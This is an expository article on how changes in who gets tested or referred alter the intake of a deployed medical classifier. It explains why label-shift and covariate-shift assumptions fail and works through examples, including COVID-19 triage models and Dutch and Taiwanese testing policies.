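# How changes in testing, referral and triage alter who reaches a deployed classifier

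## Classifiers, their intake and the label-shift assumption

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes from measured inputs. It might label a blood sample "infected" or "not infected", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers fit it on past cases whose true class they know and measure its error rates on more cases of the same kind. A hospital, bank or public agency then runs it on new cases, often without learning the true class of most of them. The old error rates hold for the new cases only if the two groups resemble each other. An epidemic or a recession can make them differ, and so can a change in who gets sent to the classifier.

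The emergency department of the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford used such a model, CURIAL-Rapide, between February and May 2021. The model predicted whether a patient had COVID-19 from their vital signs and full blood count. Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* that its result was available a median of 45 minutes after the patient arrived. The laboratory PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material and which the study treated as the correct diagnosis, took more than seven and a half hours.

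The hospital group serves a population of 600,000. Staff enrolled 520 patients for the bedside blood count, and these patients are the intake, the people whose data reached the classifier. The labelled cases are the 436 who also had a PCR test, of whom ten (2.3%) tested positive. That share is not a reliable estimate of how common infection was in Oxfordshire, because people do not come to an emergency department at random. It may be slightly off even for the intake, since 84 patients had no PCR result. A deployer would like to know the intake prevalence, the share of all cases reaching the classifier that are truly positive. A selection step is any rule, person, test or other model that decides who enters the intake.

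A classifier's intake can differ from its labelled cases much more than in Oxford. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, trained models on stored records from the Kepler University Hospital in Linz, Austria, and simulated their deployment. The models were meant to scan every routine blood test in the hospital for COVID-19. For 2020, however, the team could keep a blood test only if a PCR test followed within 48 hours, and they warn that this tilts the cohort towards patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease. Inpatients made up 60.4% of the 2019 cohort, which had no PCR requirement, and 88.0% of the 2020 cohort. Some of that increase may have occurred because the pandemic changed hospital use in general, but the labelled patients of 2020 clearly differed from the full set of patients who had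 blood taken.

### Label shift and covariate shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the true class, with y = 1 for infected and y = 0 for not infected. Then p(y) stands for the class shares and p(x) for the distribution of the inputs over the whole intake. The class-conditional distribution p(x | y) describes how the inputs are distributed among cases of one true class, for example the spread of white-cell counts among infected patients. Turned round, p(y | x) is the chance that a patient with given inputs belongs to a given class, which is what most classifiers try to estimate. The joint distribution splits in two equivalent ways:

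p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The joint distribution of inputs x and classes y can be split in two ways, and each suggests an assumption about what stays fixed when the data change. Let p be the distribution in the period when the developers measured the classifier's performance, and q the distribution in a later period. Under **label shift**, the class shares change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). Under **covariate shift**, the input distribution changes but the probability of each class given the inputs does not, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses these definitions and illustrates how differently the two behave with a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs.

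Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of the intake has pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. If an epidemic raises the share to 10%, the probability becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. Coughing is as common as before in both groups, so the label-shift assumption holds, but p(y | x) for a coughing patient has risen more than sixfold, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that both assumptions can hold in special cases, such as when the inputs completely determine the label. In ordinary diagnosis, a deployer has to choose between them.

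Both assumptions can also fail. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a real shift may change p(x) and p(y | x) at once, and that methods built for a single kind of shift cannot then correct for it.

Papers in this literature use the same terms for different things. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) treats "label shift", "prevalence shift" and "prior probability shift" as synonyms, which matches the definition above. But *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x). Its example is multiple myeloma, where better treatment raised one-year relative survival from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013, so the same patient record came to imply a different outcome. Many other writers would call that concept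 shift, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines as a change in both p(x | y) and p(y | x). "Sample selection bias" is also ambiguous, because Lipton and colleagues give it as another name for covariate shift, although selection can produce other kinds of shift as well. From here on, label shift means only that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same in every class.

### The adjusted count

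A deployer who knew the true class of every case could count the classifier's errors each month. Dombrowski and colleagues call this check attractive but often infeasible, because the true labels are missing. The deployer always knows the flag rate, however, which is the share of cases that the classifier marks as positive.

Lipton and colleagues open with a hospital whose pneumonia model was trained on a year of chest X-rays in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. For months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. They ask whether the model is still accurate and what share of patients actually have pneumonia.

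In validation data, sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. For CURIAL-Rapide in Oxford, Soltan and colleagues found a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 85.4%, so the false-positive rate was 14.6%. Few of the patients were infected, so the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 52.9% to 97.8%.

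Each of these rates describes one true class at a time. A fixed classifier responds only to x, so if the inputs within each class keep their distribution, it flags the same share of each class as before. Label shift therefore keeps sensitivity and false-positive rate constant however much the class shares move. Call the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f, the flag rate r and the unknown intake prevalence θ. The flags come from true positives and true negatives, and solving for θ gives the adjusted count:

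r = s θ + f (1 − θ)

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% flags 32% of this month's patients, the adjusted count is (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20, so a fifth of the intake is infected. Among 1,000 patients, the classifier would flag 160 of the 200 infected and 160 of the 800 uninfected, for a total of 320, matching the 32% observed. The deployer also learns, without any new outcome labels, that only half the flags are correct.

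Of the quantities in the first equation, the deployer can observe only the flag rate r this month, not the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f or the prevalence. Label shift is an attractive assumption because it lets the deployer reuse the old values of s and f and solve for prevalence. Suppose, though, that sensitivity has fallen to 60% while the false-positive rate has stayed at 20%. A flag rate of 32% then means a prevalence of 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%, but the adjusted count still uses the old sensitivity and returns 20%. The deployer cannot detect this error from the flag rate alone.

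When a disease is rare, even a small change in the false-positive rate can distort the prevalence estimate. With the Oxford figures and a true prevalence of 2.3%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 14.6% to 17%, still within the study's margin of error, would bring the flag rate to about 18.6%. Adjusting that rate with the old 14.6% figure would give an estimated prevalence of 5.5%. A monitoring dashboard could then show infections more than doubling in a month even though the true prevalence had not changed.

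With more than two classes the same reasoning needs a table of numbers in place of two. Black-box shift estimation, the method that Lipton and colleagues propose, is this multi-class form. Its ingredient is the confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of cases of true class j that the classifier assigns to class i. If μ lists the unknown class shares in the new intake and m lists the shares of the classifier's outputs there, then

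m = C μ, and so μ = C⁻¹ m

For two classes, the determinant of C is s − f, the denominator of the adjusted count. When the classifier flags both classes at the same rate, s − f is zero, the matrix has no inverse and the outputs carry no information about prevalence. If the matrix is invertible, the training data contain every class that occurs in the new intake, and label shift holds, the method provably converges on the right class shares as the samples grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. A weak classifier needs more data, however. Lipton and colleagues credit the idea to a 1966 epidemiology paper by Buck and Gart, which they found only after submitting their own.

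The experiments used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and created the shift by resampling the classes in new proportions, for instance by removing some of the fives from the training data. The label-shift assumption therefore held by construction. The results show that the estimator works well when the assumption holds, but they are not evidence of how often it holds in a clinic.

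Switching to maximum likelihood does not avoid the assumption. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies this method, which he considers probably the most common approach, and it also assumes a fixed p(x | y). He proves that if a small fraction of the new cases comes from a foreign distribution, the harm to the estimate depends on the size of that fraction and not on what the foreign cases look like. This guarantee covers a few unusual patients, but a new testing rule can alter most of the intake, and the guarantee is then of little use.

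### Why medicine seems to satisfy it

*Dive into Deep Learning* gives the standard justification, that label shift is appropriate in diagnosis "because diseases cause symptoms". Lipton and colleagues reason the same way, though they call the assumption strong as well as reasonable.

The first premise is that the disease causes the features the classifier uses. This is reasonable for laboratory values and X-ray findings; infection changes a patient's blood count, for example. But real classifiers use more than symptoms. The Linz models also received the patient's age, sex and admission type, along with 100 yes-or-no entries recording which blood values the laboratory had measured. The virus does not cause a patient's age, and which tests a doctor orders depends at least as much on the doctor and the hospital's routines as on the disease.

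The second premise is that a disease produces the same symptoms however common it is. One person's pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray whether a hundred other people in the city have it or ten thousand. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes label shift as the case in which disease rates differ across hospitals "but symptoms present identically", and Lecestre similarly takes the assumption to mean that the proportions have changed while the symptoms have not. The exceptions, such as the new virus mutations that Roland and colleagues mention, involve changes in the disease itself. Over a few months with one variant in circulation, the premise is often reasonable.

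People conclude from these two premises that the class-conditional distribution p(x | y) is stable, but this also requires that **people enter the intake in the same way as before**, which the usual statement of the argument leaves out. The two premises are about what a disease does to a person, while p(x | y) describes a group, the infected (or uninfected) people who reached the classifier.

Suppose a hospital tests only patients with a fever, so every infected person in the intake has one. The hospital then starts testing everyone it admits, and the intake begins to include infected people without a fever. The virus affects each person as it did before, but the distribution of inputs within the infected class has changed. The old sensitivity describes only infected patients with a fever, who are now just part of that class.

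The label-shift assumption is even more likely to fail for the uninfected class, because "no COVID-19" is not a disease and has no symptoms of its own. The class includes people with influenza, heart failure or broken wrists, as well as healthy people, in proportions that depend on whom the hospital tests. The fact that diseases cause symptoms gives no reason to expect those proportions to stay constant.

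The examples that writers use to explain label shift leave unstated the assumption that patients are selected for testing in the same way before and after the shift. Lecestre's example is an epidemic in which the proportion of diseased people "being tested" goes up. That can happen because the disease has spread or because doctors have become more selective about whom they test, but only the first fits his reading that nothing but the proportions has changed. The pneumonia model of Lipton and colleagues learned from X-rays taken over the previous year, presumably because a physician had some reason to order each one. If physicians start sending patients with milder coughs in January, the pneumonia cases among the new X-rays will be milder too, and part of the jump in the flag rate will be unrelated to the season's true burden of disease. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that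 neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both x and y. But a selection step can break the label-shift assumption without affecting anyone's disease or measurements, because it changes which people reach the classifier.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes an extreme case from a start-up that some of the textbook's authors once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it asked university students to give blood and used them as the healthy controls. Because sick and healthy people were recruited from such different groups, a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without learning anything about the disease. The textbook classifies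 this as extreme covariate shift. By the definitions above, p(y | x) was also wrong, because nearly anyone in the company's data with an older man's blood was sick, which is not true of the older men who would have taken the finished test. The advisers told the company that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem, and the money it had spent was largely wasted.

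## How selection changes the inputs within each class

The start-up's mistake was easy to see because the company had recruited its sick and healthy donors in different ways. Most selection steps are subtler. Some break the label-shift assumption while hardly changing the size of the intake, and others more than double the intake prevalence without breaking the assumption. To tell which steps break it, a deployer needs the **selection probability** π(x, y), the chance that a person with inputs x and true class y enters the intake.

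The chance of selection can depend on y even when nobody knows y at the time, because a doctor sees more than the classifier does. Among patients with identical blood counts, those who are infected are more likely to look ill, so doctors refer them more often.

### The selection formula

Let p(x | y) describe everyone who could reach the classifier, for instance all the people in a hospital's catchment area. The chance that a member of class y has inputs x and also enters the intake is p(x | y) π(x, y). Adding this up over all possible inputs gives π(y), the average selection probability in class y. Dividing the one by the other gives the distribution of inputs among the members of class y who get in:

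p(x | y, selected) = p(x | y) π(x, y) / π(y)

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) derives this formula for any number of classes. The factor π(x, y) / π(y) divides the chance of being selected for people in class y with inputs x by the average chance for that class. Inputs with an above-average chance of selection become more common within the class, and those with a below-average chance become rarer.

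If 600 of 1,000 infected people have a fever, and a hospital tests 90% of those with a fever and 30% of those without, it tests 540 people with a fever and 120 without. π(1) is therefore 660 / 1,000, or 66%. By the formula, the share of infected people in the intake who have a fever is 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.66, or about 82%, up from 60% in the population. Testing 66% of each group would have produced an intake of the same size but kept the share at 60%.

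Selection changes the class shares when the averages π(1) and π(0) differ. If π(x, y) varies with x within a class, selection also changes the distribution of that class's inputs, so the label shift assumption fails between the population and the intake.

In principle, a deployer could invert the formula to recover the population's distribution from the intake. Tasche considers this of limited practical use, because estimating the selection probabilities for each class requires knowing the true classes of people who never entered the intake.

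### Comparing an old policy with a new one

A deployer usually has a narrower question than how the intake differs from the population. The developers measured the error rates on an intake that some policy had already selected, and now the policy has changed. Call the old policy 0 and the new one 1, and suppose for the moment that the population itself stays the same. Writing the selection formula for each policy and dividing gives

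p₁(x | y) / p₀(x | y) = [π₁(x, y) / π₀(x, y)] × [π₀(y) / π₁(y)]

The last bracket has a single value for each class, so the left side can equal 1 for every x only if the other bracket is also constant within the class. Therefore, **label shift holds between two policies only if the ratio π₁(x, y) / π₀(x, y) depends on y alone**.

Covariate shift has a matching condition. For a person with inputs x, the odds of being infected are p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 0 | x), and selection multiplies these odds by π(x, 1) / π(x, 0). Between the two policies, the odds therefore change by the factor

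[π₁(x, 1) / π₀(x, 1)] / [π₁(x, 0) / π₀(x, 0)]

This factor is 1 when the ratio of new to old selection probability is the same in both classes. **Covariate shift holds between two policies only if the ratio depends on x alone.**

The conditions generalise a classification by Zadrozny (2004). *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* compared a selected sample with the whole population and distinguished four cases: random selection, selection that depends only on the inputs, selection that depends only on the class, and selection for which no such independence holds. This is the comparison above with an old policy that admits everybody, so π₀ = 1. Zadrozny observed that selection based only on the inputs leaves p(y | x) unchanged. Tasche proves the converse, that p(y | x) is unchanged only if selection is independent of the class given the inputs.

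Writing the conditions as a ratio shows that even a badly unrepresentative intake does not harm monitoring as long as it stays unrepresentative in the same way. If a hospital tests only feverish patients both this year and last, its sensitivity estimate is correct for the patients it tests, though not for the city as a whole.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same under label shift but can change under covariate shift, even though the chance of infection at given inputs does not. Suppose age is an input and the classifier misses more infections in old people than in young people. If the hospital starts to test more old people, regardless of whether they are infected, sensitivity falls although every predicted probability is as accurate as before. The adjusted count uses sensitivity, so it fails here too.

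A stable p(y | x) does not protect every learning method from biased sampling. Zadrozny drew training samples from the Adult dataset, a public benchmark, so that people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people. She trained four kinds of model on these samples and tested them on unbiased data. As the training set grew, the harm from biased sampling shrank for logistic regression, but the error rate rose for naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the inputs as independent within each class.

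*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns against treating the two assumptions as mirror images with x and y swapped. The deployer can measure how p(x) has changed from the new inputs, but does not know the new class shares. The deployer also cannot tell from unlabelled inputs which kind of shift has occurred. Tasche notes that the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates from the same data, so the choice between them matters, and it has to be based on information from outside the data.

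### Selection on something the classifier does not see

A **selection variable** is whatever a selection step looks at, such as a fever, an age or an earlier test result. Write z for its value and σ(z) for the chance that the step admits a person with that value. The selection probability is then the average of σ(z) over all the people who share the same inputs and class:

π(x, y) = Σ σ(z) p(z | x, y), summed over the values of z

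If z is one of the classifier's inputs, x determines σ(z), so the average depends only on x. If z varies with the class but is independent of x within each class, the average depends only on y. In the remaining cases, z is related to x within each class and carries information about the class that x does not. The average then usually depends on both x and y, and neither assumption holds.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) simulates how selection affects a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT scan. Volume is a quantity and not a class, but the same reasoning applies. Patients receive a contrast agent before the scan, and in this simplified example the image value is the volume plus the dose plus random noise. If researchers discard poor-quality scans, selection depends on the image, which the model receives, and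 the relation between image and volume stays the same. But that relation can change if patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the training data and the dose is not given to the model.

Without noise, an image value of 10 can come from a volume of 9 with a dose of 1, or a volume of 6 with a dose of 4. A model trained mostly on high doses will predict a volume of roughly 6 for an image value of 10, and it will underestimate tumour volume in low-dose patients because p(y | x) has changed. The distribution of images at a given volume has also changed, since a tumour of volume 6 gives an image value of 7 at the low dose and 10 at the high one. If doctors choose the dose without regard to tumour size, volumes have the same distribution in both groups. A monitor that assumed label shift would still report larger tumours if image values rose.

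*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, by Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), makes the more general point that selection can change p(y | x) even if it doesn't depend directly on the inputs or the outcome. In their example, a model trained on people who complained of chest pain predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, and it overestimates cholesterol at every level of blood pressure. Collecting data from more such people would not help. Federici and colleagues prove that if selection changes p(y | x), a model that fits the selected data perfectly must make errors on the people left out.

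Zadrozny's remedy is to give the classifier every variable that affects selection. Adding the dose as a second input would return the tumour model to the covariate-shift case. She considered selection on the inputs the most important case in practice, and argued that even where it does not strictly hold, assuming it is more realistic than assuming no bias. That is a fair defence against assuming no bias, but it offers less reassurance in a clinic, where a nurse's impression of how sick somebody looks affects who gets tested and is rarely recorded in a usable form. The assumption remains common. For example, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which treats covariate shift together with missing outcome labels, also assumes that selection depends only on observed variables.

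Recording the selection variable is not always enough, because a selection step can depend on the combination of an input and the true class. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, describe a hospital that screens for meningitis using blood pressure and whether the patient takes beta blockers, drugs that lower blood pressure. A local chronic-care facility looks after people on beta blockers, so those without meningitis rarely come to the hospital. Suppose the facility is new and halves hospital visits by people who take beta blockers and do not have meningitis, while everyone else's visits stay the same. The ratio π₁ / π₀ is then 0.5 for this combination of input and class and 1 for all others. The odds of meningitis double among beta-blocker patients at the hospital, although the drug and the disease affect the body as before.

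A change in the ages of diseased patients can also alter the inputs within a class, even when prevalence stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example in which half the population is over 40. At first 40% of the older half and 20% of the younger half have a disease; later the figures are 50% and 10%. The overall share is 30% both times, but the share of diseased people who are over 40 rises from two thirds to five sixths. If the disease causes stronger symptoms in older people, the average diseased person now has stronger symptoms, even though symptoms at any given age are unchanged. A selection step that favours older infected people produces the same pattern in an intake. Because p(x | y) remains stable within each age group, a deployer who knows the selection variable can often estimate group by group.

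### Extra capacity and earlier tests

The conditions are easiest to misapply when a change in the workflow looks large. Suppose a clinic can test one in four of the people who meet its testing criteria, and picks them by lottery. It then doubles its capacity and tests one in two, with the same criteria and the same lottery. Every selection probability doubles, so π₁ / π₀ is 2 for all x and y. This causes no shift of any kind, so the old error rates and prevalence still apply to the intake, which is now twice the size.

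If a clinic assigns test places by lottery, adding places doesn't change the mix of severity within each class. A clinic that tests the sickest people first would give the extra places to people who are less sick. Their probability of being tested would rise from close to zero, while that of the sickest would hardly change because the clinic was already testing nearly all of them. The ratio of new to old testing probability would then vary with severity within each class, even if the clinic kept the same written criteria.

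In this example, only people who test positive on an earlier test reach the classifier. The earlier test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Of 1,000 people tested, 100 are infected. 90 of the infected people and 270 of the 900 uninfected people test positive, so the prevalence among people who reach the classifier is 90 / 360, or 25%, up from 10% before the test.

Whether this change breaks label shift depends on which people the test gets wrong. Suppose that, within each class, the test's errors are independent of the classifier's inputs. For example, the classifier might read chest X-rays, while the test is a swab that misses an infection when the nurse takes a poor sample. Then π(x, y) is 0.9 for every infected person and 0.3 for every uninfected person, whatever the X-ray looks like. The old policy sent everyone, so the ratio of the new π to the old depends only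 on y, and label shift still holds. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% flags 72 of the 90 infected people and 54 of the 270 uninfected people, which is 35% of the intake. The adjusted count is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 25%, exactly the infected share of the intake.

The result changes if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. A person in the first days of an infection may have too little virus for the swab and too little lung damage for the X-ray. Statisticians measure such agreement by a covariance c, the amount by which the chance that both tests are positive exceeds what independent errors would give. For infected people,

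P(both positive | infected) = s_e s + c

where s_e is the sensitivity of the earlier test and s that of the classifier. Dividing by s_e gives the classifier's sensitivity among the infected people who reach it, s + c / s_e. The same argument for the uninfected gives a false-positive rate of f + c / f_e, with f_e the false-positive rate of the earlier test.

Suppose the covariance c is 0.03 in both classes, which is modest. The classifier now flags 75 of the 90 infected people and 81 of the 270 uninfected. Its sensitivity rises to 83%, but its false-positive rate rises more, to 30%, because dividing c by 0.3 instead of 0.9 triples its effect. The flag rate is 43%, and adjusting it with the old rates gives an estimate of 39% infected, when the true share is still 25%.

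An earlier test and the classifier are unlikely to err independently, although independence is a convenient assumption. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers it tenable only for tests that rely on different biology, such as PCR and the inspection of diseased tissue. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a modelling study of COVID-19 testing, assumes in its main analysis that the tests err independently and that viral load and symptoms do not affect the result. It relaxes the independence assumption only in a supplement. For repeat stool tests for bowel cancer, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence the simplest assumption but positive correlation the more plausible one. Where there are no data on the correlation, it advises trying low, moderate and high values, and a deployer can do the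 same with c. The correlation is likely to be stronger when the earlier test is a model that uses some of the same inputs as the classifier.

Real workflows often combine several steps. A clinic might invite people by age, which the classifier sees, and then apply the swab. If the swab's errors don't depend on age, the selection ratio is a function of x multiplied by a function of y. Each step on its own would satisfy one of the two assumptions, but together they satisfy neither. Tasche studies this pattern under the name factorizable joint shift and finds that unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine the shift. With two classes, and provided that no inputs identify the class with certainty, any prevalence between 0 and 100% is compatible with the inputs the deployer observes. If the deployer knew the age rule here, they could correct for age, leaving ordinary label shift.

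### A testing expansion worked through

The most common change is probably from testing only people with symptoms to also testing some people without them. Suppose 2% of a population of 100,000 are infected. Symptoms occur in 60% of the infected and, from other causes, in 5% of everyone else. Under the old rule, the hospital tests everyone with symptoms and nobody else. Under the new rule, it also tests a random 20% of the people without symptoms.

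The classifier finds infections more easily in people with symptoms, but it also raises more false alarms among them because their other illnesses resemble the infection. The last column gives the share of each group that the classifier flags.

| Group | People | In the intake, old rule | In the intake, new rule | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 80% |
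| Infected, no symptoms | 800 | 0 | 160 | 50% |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 20% |
| Uninfected, no symptoms | 93,100 | 0 | 18,620 | 2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,100 | 24,880 | |

Under the old rule, 1,200 of the 6,100 people in the intake are infected, a prevalence of 19.7%. The developers record this prevalence, along with the classifier's sensitivity of 80% and false-positive rate of 20%.

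Under the new rule, the intake includes 1,360 infected people among 24,880, a prevalence of 5.5%. The classifier flags 960 of the infected people with symptoms and 80 of those without, so its sensitivity falls only slightly, to 1,040 / 1,360, or 76%. It also flags 980 of the uninfected people with symptoms and about 372 of those without, so the false-positive rate drops from 20% to 1,352 / 23,520, or 5.7%. Nearly all the change is in the uninfected class, which used to consist entirely of people with some other illness and now consists mostly of people who feel fine.

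In total the classifier flags 2,392 people, or 9.6% of the intake. A deployer who trusts the old rates computes

θ = (0.096 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ −0.17

or a prevalence of about minus 17%. Chance cannot explain a result this far below zero in samples of this size. The flag rate has fallen below the old false-positive rate, and no mixture of the two old classes could produce that.

Correcting the individual predictions by label shift also gives wrong results. Before the change, 960 of 1,940 flagged people were infected, so a flagged person had a 49% chance of being infected. The standard correction under label shift multiplies the old probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Tasche gives the general form. The correction requires the new prevalence, and the estimate of minus 17% is unusable, so the calculation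 here uses the true figure of 5.5%, assumed to come from a separate survey. The weight for "infected" is then 0.49 × 5.5 / 19.7, or about 0.14, and the weight for "not infected" is 0.51 × 94.5 / 80.3, or about 0.59. The corrected chance of infection is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.59), or roughly 19%.

The true figure is 1,040 of 2,392, or 43%, so the old estimate of 49% was much closer than the corrected one. The correction assumes that the classifier falsely flags the thousands of new uninfected people at the old rate of 20%, but it flags only 2% of them. A doctor relying on the corrected figure would think a flagged patient had a one-in-five chance of being infected, when the chance is closer to one in two.

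### When the wrong estimate looks plausible

A deployer can see that an estimated prevalence of minus 17% is wrong, but smaller expansions of testing don't produce such an obvious error. The next table varies only the share of symptomless people whom the hospital tests.

| Symptomless people tested | True intake prevalence | Flag rate | Adjusted count with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.7% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
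| 1% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| 2% | 15.2% | 24.9% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 19.0% | −1.6% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 9.6% | −17.3% |

The adjusted count of 2% is about half the true prevalence but looks reasonable, so a hospital that began testing a few symptomless people before surgery might conclude that an outbreak was ending.

A change in the other direction never produces an impossible figure in this example. Suppose the developers measured the classifier under the broad rule, with a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, and the hospital then goes back to testing only people with symptoms. The flag rate is 31.8%, and the adjusted count is about 37%, although the true prevalence is 19.7%. A dashboard would show a severe wave of infection, and nobody could tell from the figure alone that it was wrong.

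Some statistical methods hide impossible estimates that would otherwise reveal a problem. Epidemiologists call the adjusted count the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a methods paper on antibody surveys, replaces negative values of this estimator with zero. That is sensible in a survey of a rare infection, because chance will often make the estimate slightly negative when the true prevalence is near zero. Applied to the expanded testing programme, the same rule would report a prevalence of 0% for an intake with 1,360 infected people in it. A monitoring system should keep both the raw and truncated values.

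### People the old rule never tested

A deployer can respond by reweighting the old data, giving more weight to kinds of patients who are rare in the old intake but common in the new one, and then recomputing the error rates. Zadrozny's correction does this with weights inversely proportional to the selection probability. It requires that probability to be above zero for every x, as does Tasche's model of selection.

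The old rule in the example violates this requirement. It gave people without symptoms a selection probability of zero, so the ratio π₁ / π₀ is undefined for them. All 1,200 infected people in the old data have symptoms, so the deployer cannot learn by reweighting them that the classifier catches only half of symptomless infections. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. Weighting can correct a shortage of women but not their complete absence.

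Giving the classifier symptoms as an input does not solve this problem. Selection would then depend on x alone, and the covariate-shift condition would hold wherever both rules admit people. But for people without symptoms, there is no old p(y | x) to carry over. The model will still produce a number for them by extrapolating from people with symptoms, but Federici and colleagues point out that such predictions have no guarantees without further assumptions.

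The old data meet Lipton and colleagues' requirement for training data because they include both infected and uninfected people. The requirement covers only which classes appear because label shift assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and that assumption has failed here.

A few people without symptoms in the old data would make reweighting mathematically possible but wouldn't help much. If the old rule had tested one in a thousand of them, the old intake would have held about 93 uninfected people without symptoms and, on average, 0.8 infected ones. Raising that rate to one in five multiplies their chance of selection by 200, so each of them would count 200 times as much as a patient with symptoms. The estimate of how well the classifier finds infections without symptoms would then depend on one person or none.

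Narrowing the intake is a much easier problem than widening it, because the broad old data already include everyone the new rule admits. The hospital that got 37% after returning to symptomatic testing could drop the symptomless patients from its validation data and recompute the rates. It would then get a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, which give the correct prevalence of 19.7%. To do this, it would need a record of who had symptoms, but no new outcome labels. The hospital that expanded its testing has to find out the true class of at least some of the new people.

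## Selection on symptoms and the expansion of COVID-19 testing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, PCR tests were scarce, and health authorities generally kept them for people who were seriously ill or had a known exposure. As capacity grew, they opened testing to anyone with symptoms and then to many people without symptoms. They later cut testing back. A classifier used throughout would have received a different mix of infected and uninfected people at each stage, even if the virus had never mutated.

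### A changing rule in the Netherlands

*Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance* (Wieland-Jorna, Verheij and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to track infections in Dutch nursing homes from residents' health records. At first, the Netherlands could not test everyone with symptoms. Nursing-home staff gained access to tests on 6 April 2020, and residents gained easier access on 10 April. In June, testing opened to everyone with symptoms.

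Under an exception to the April rule, once two residents of a ward had a confirmed infection, staff recorded every other resident there with symptoms as a confirmed case, without a test. Infected residents without symptoms could not enter the data this way, so symptoms partly defined who counted as infected. Wieland-Jorna and colleagues list the changing policy among the barriers to following infections over time. The project stopped collecting data at the end of 2020, partly because the municipal test results had by then become a better source, with one rule for everybody who had symptoms.

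By November 2020, the standard rule also admitted people without symptoms if they had been in contact with a COVID-19 patient or had returned from a high-risk country. *Community-based SARS-CoV-2 testing in low-income neighbourhoods in Rotterdam* (Vink, Iglói and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot in which test sites in three neighbourhoods invited all residents, with or without symptoms, from 24 November 2020 to 5 March 2021. Of the 19,773 people tested, about half walked in and the rest made an appointment. Among walk-in visitors, 31.7% had symptoms, compared with 75.7% of those with an appointment.

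A different share of infected people cannot fully explain that difference, as label shift would require, because the published counts show that symptoms also differed between the two routes within each class. Among visitors who tested positive, 40% of the walk-ins had no symptoms, against 17% of those with an appointment. Among those who tested negative, the figures were 70% and 25%. The walk-ins were also older, with a median age of 51 against 34, although both routes led to largely the same sites.

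In the largest neighbourhood, diagnosis relied on a rapid antigen test, which misses some infections. But the gap also appears in the one neighbourhood that offered both routes and used PCR for diagnosis. There, 30 of the 96 infected walk-ins had no symptoms, compared with 6 of the 71 infected people who came by appointment.

Taiwan provides an example of the later contraction in testing. Chi, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *To PCR or not?*, explain that until late May 2022 people there needed a PCR test to confirm an infection. They needed the result to get antiviral drugs, take sick leave and claim on insurance, as several companies had sold cheap policies that paid NT$50,000 to anyone who had to quarantine. On 26 May the government began to accept rapid tests as confirmation. PCR tests at the authors' hospital fell from 21,314 in May to 6,158 in June.

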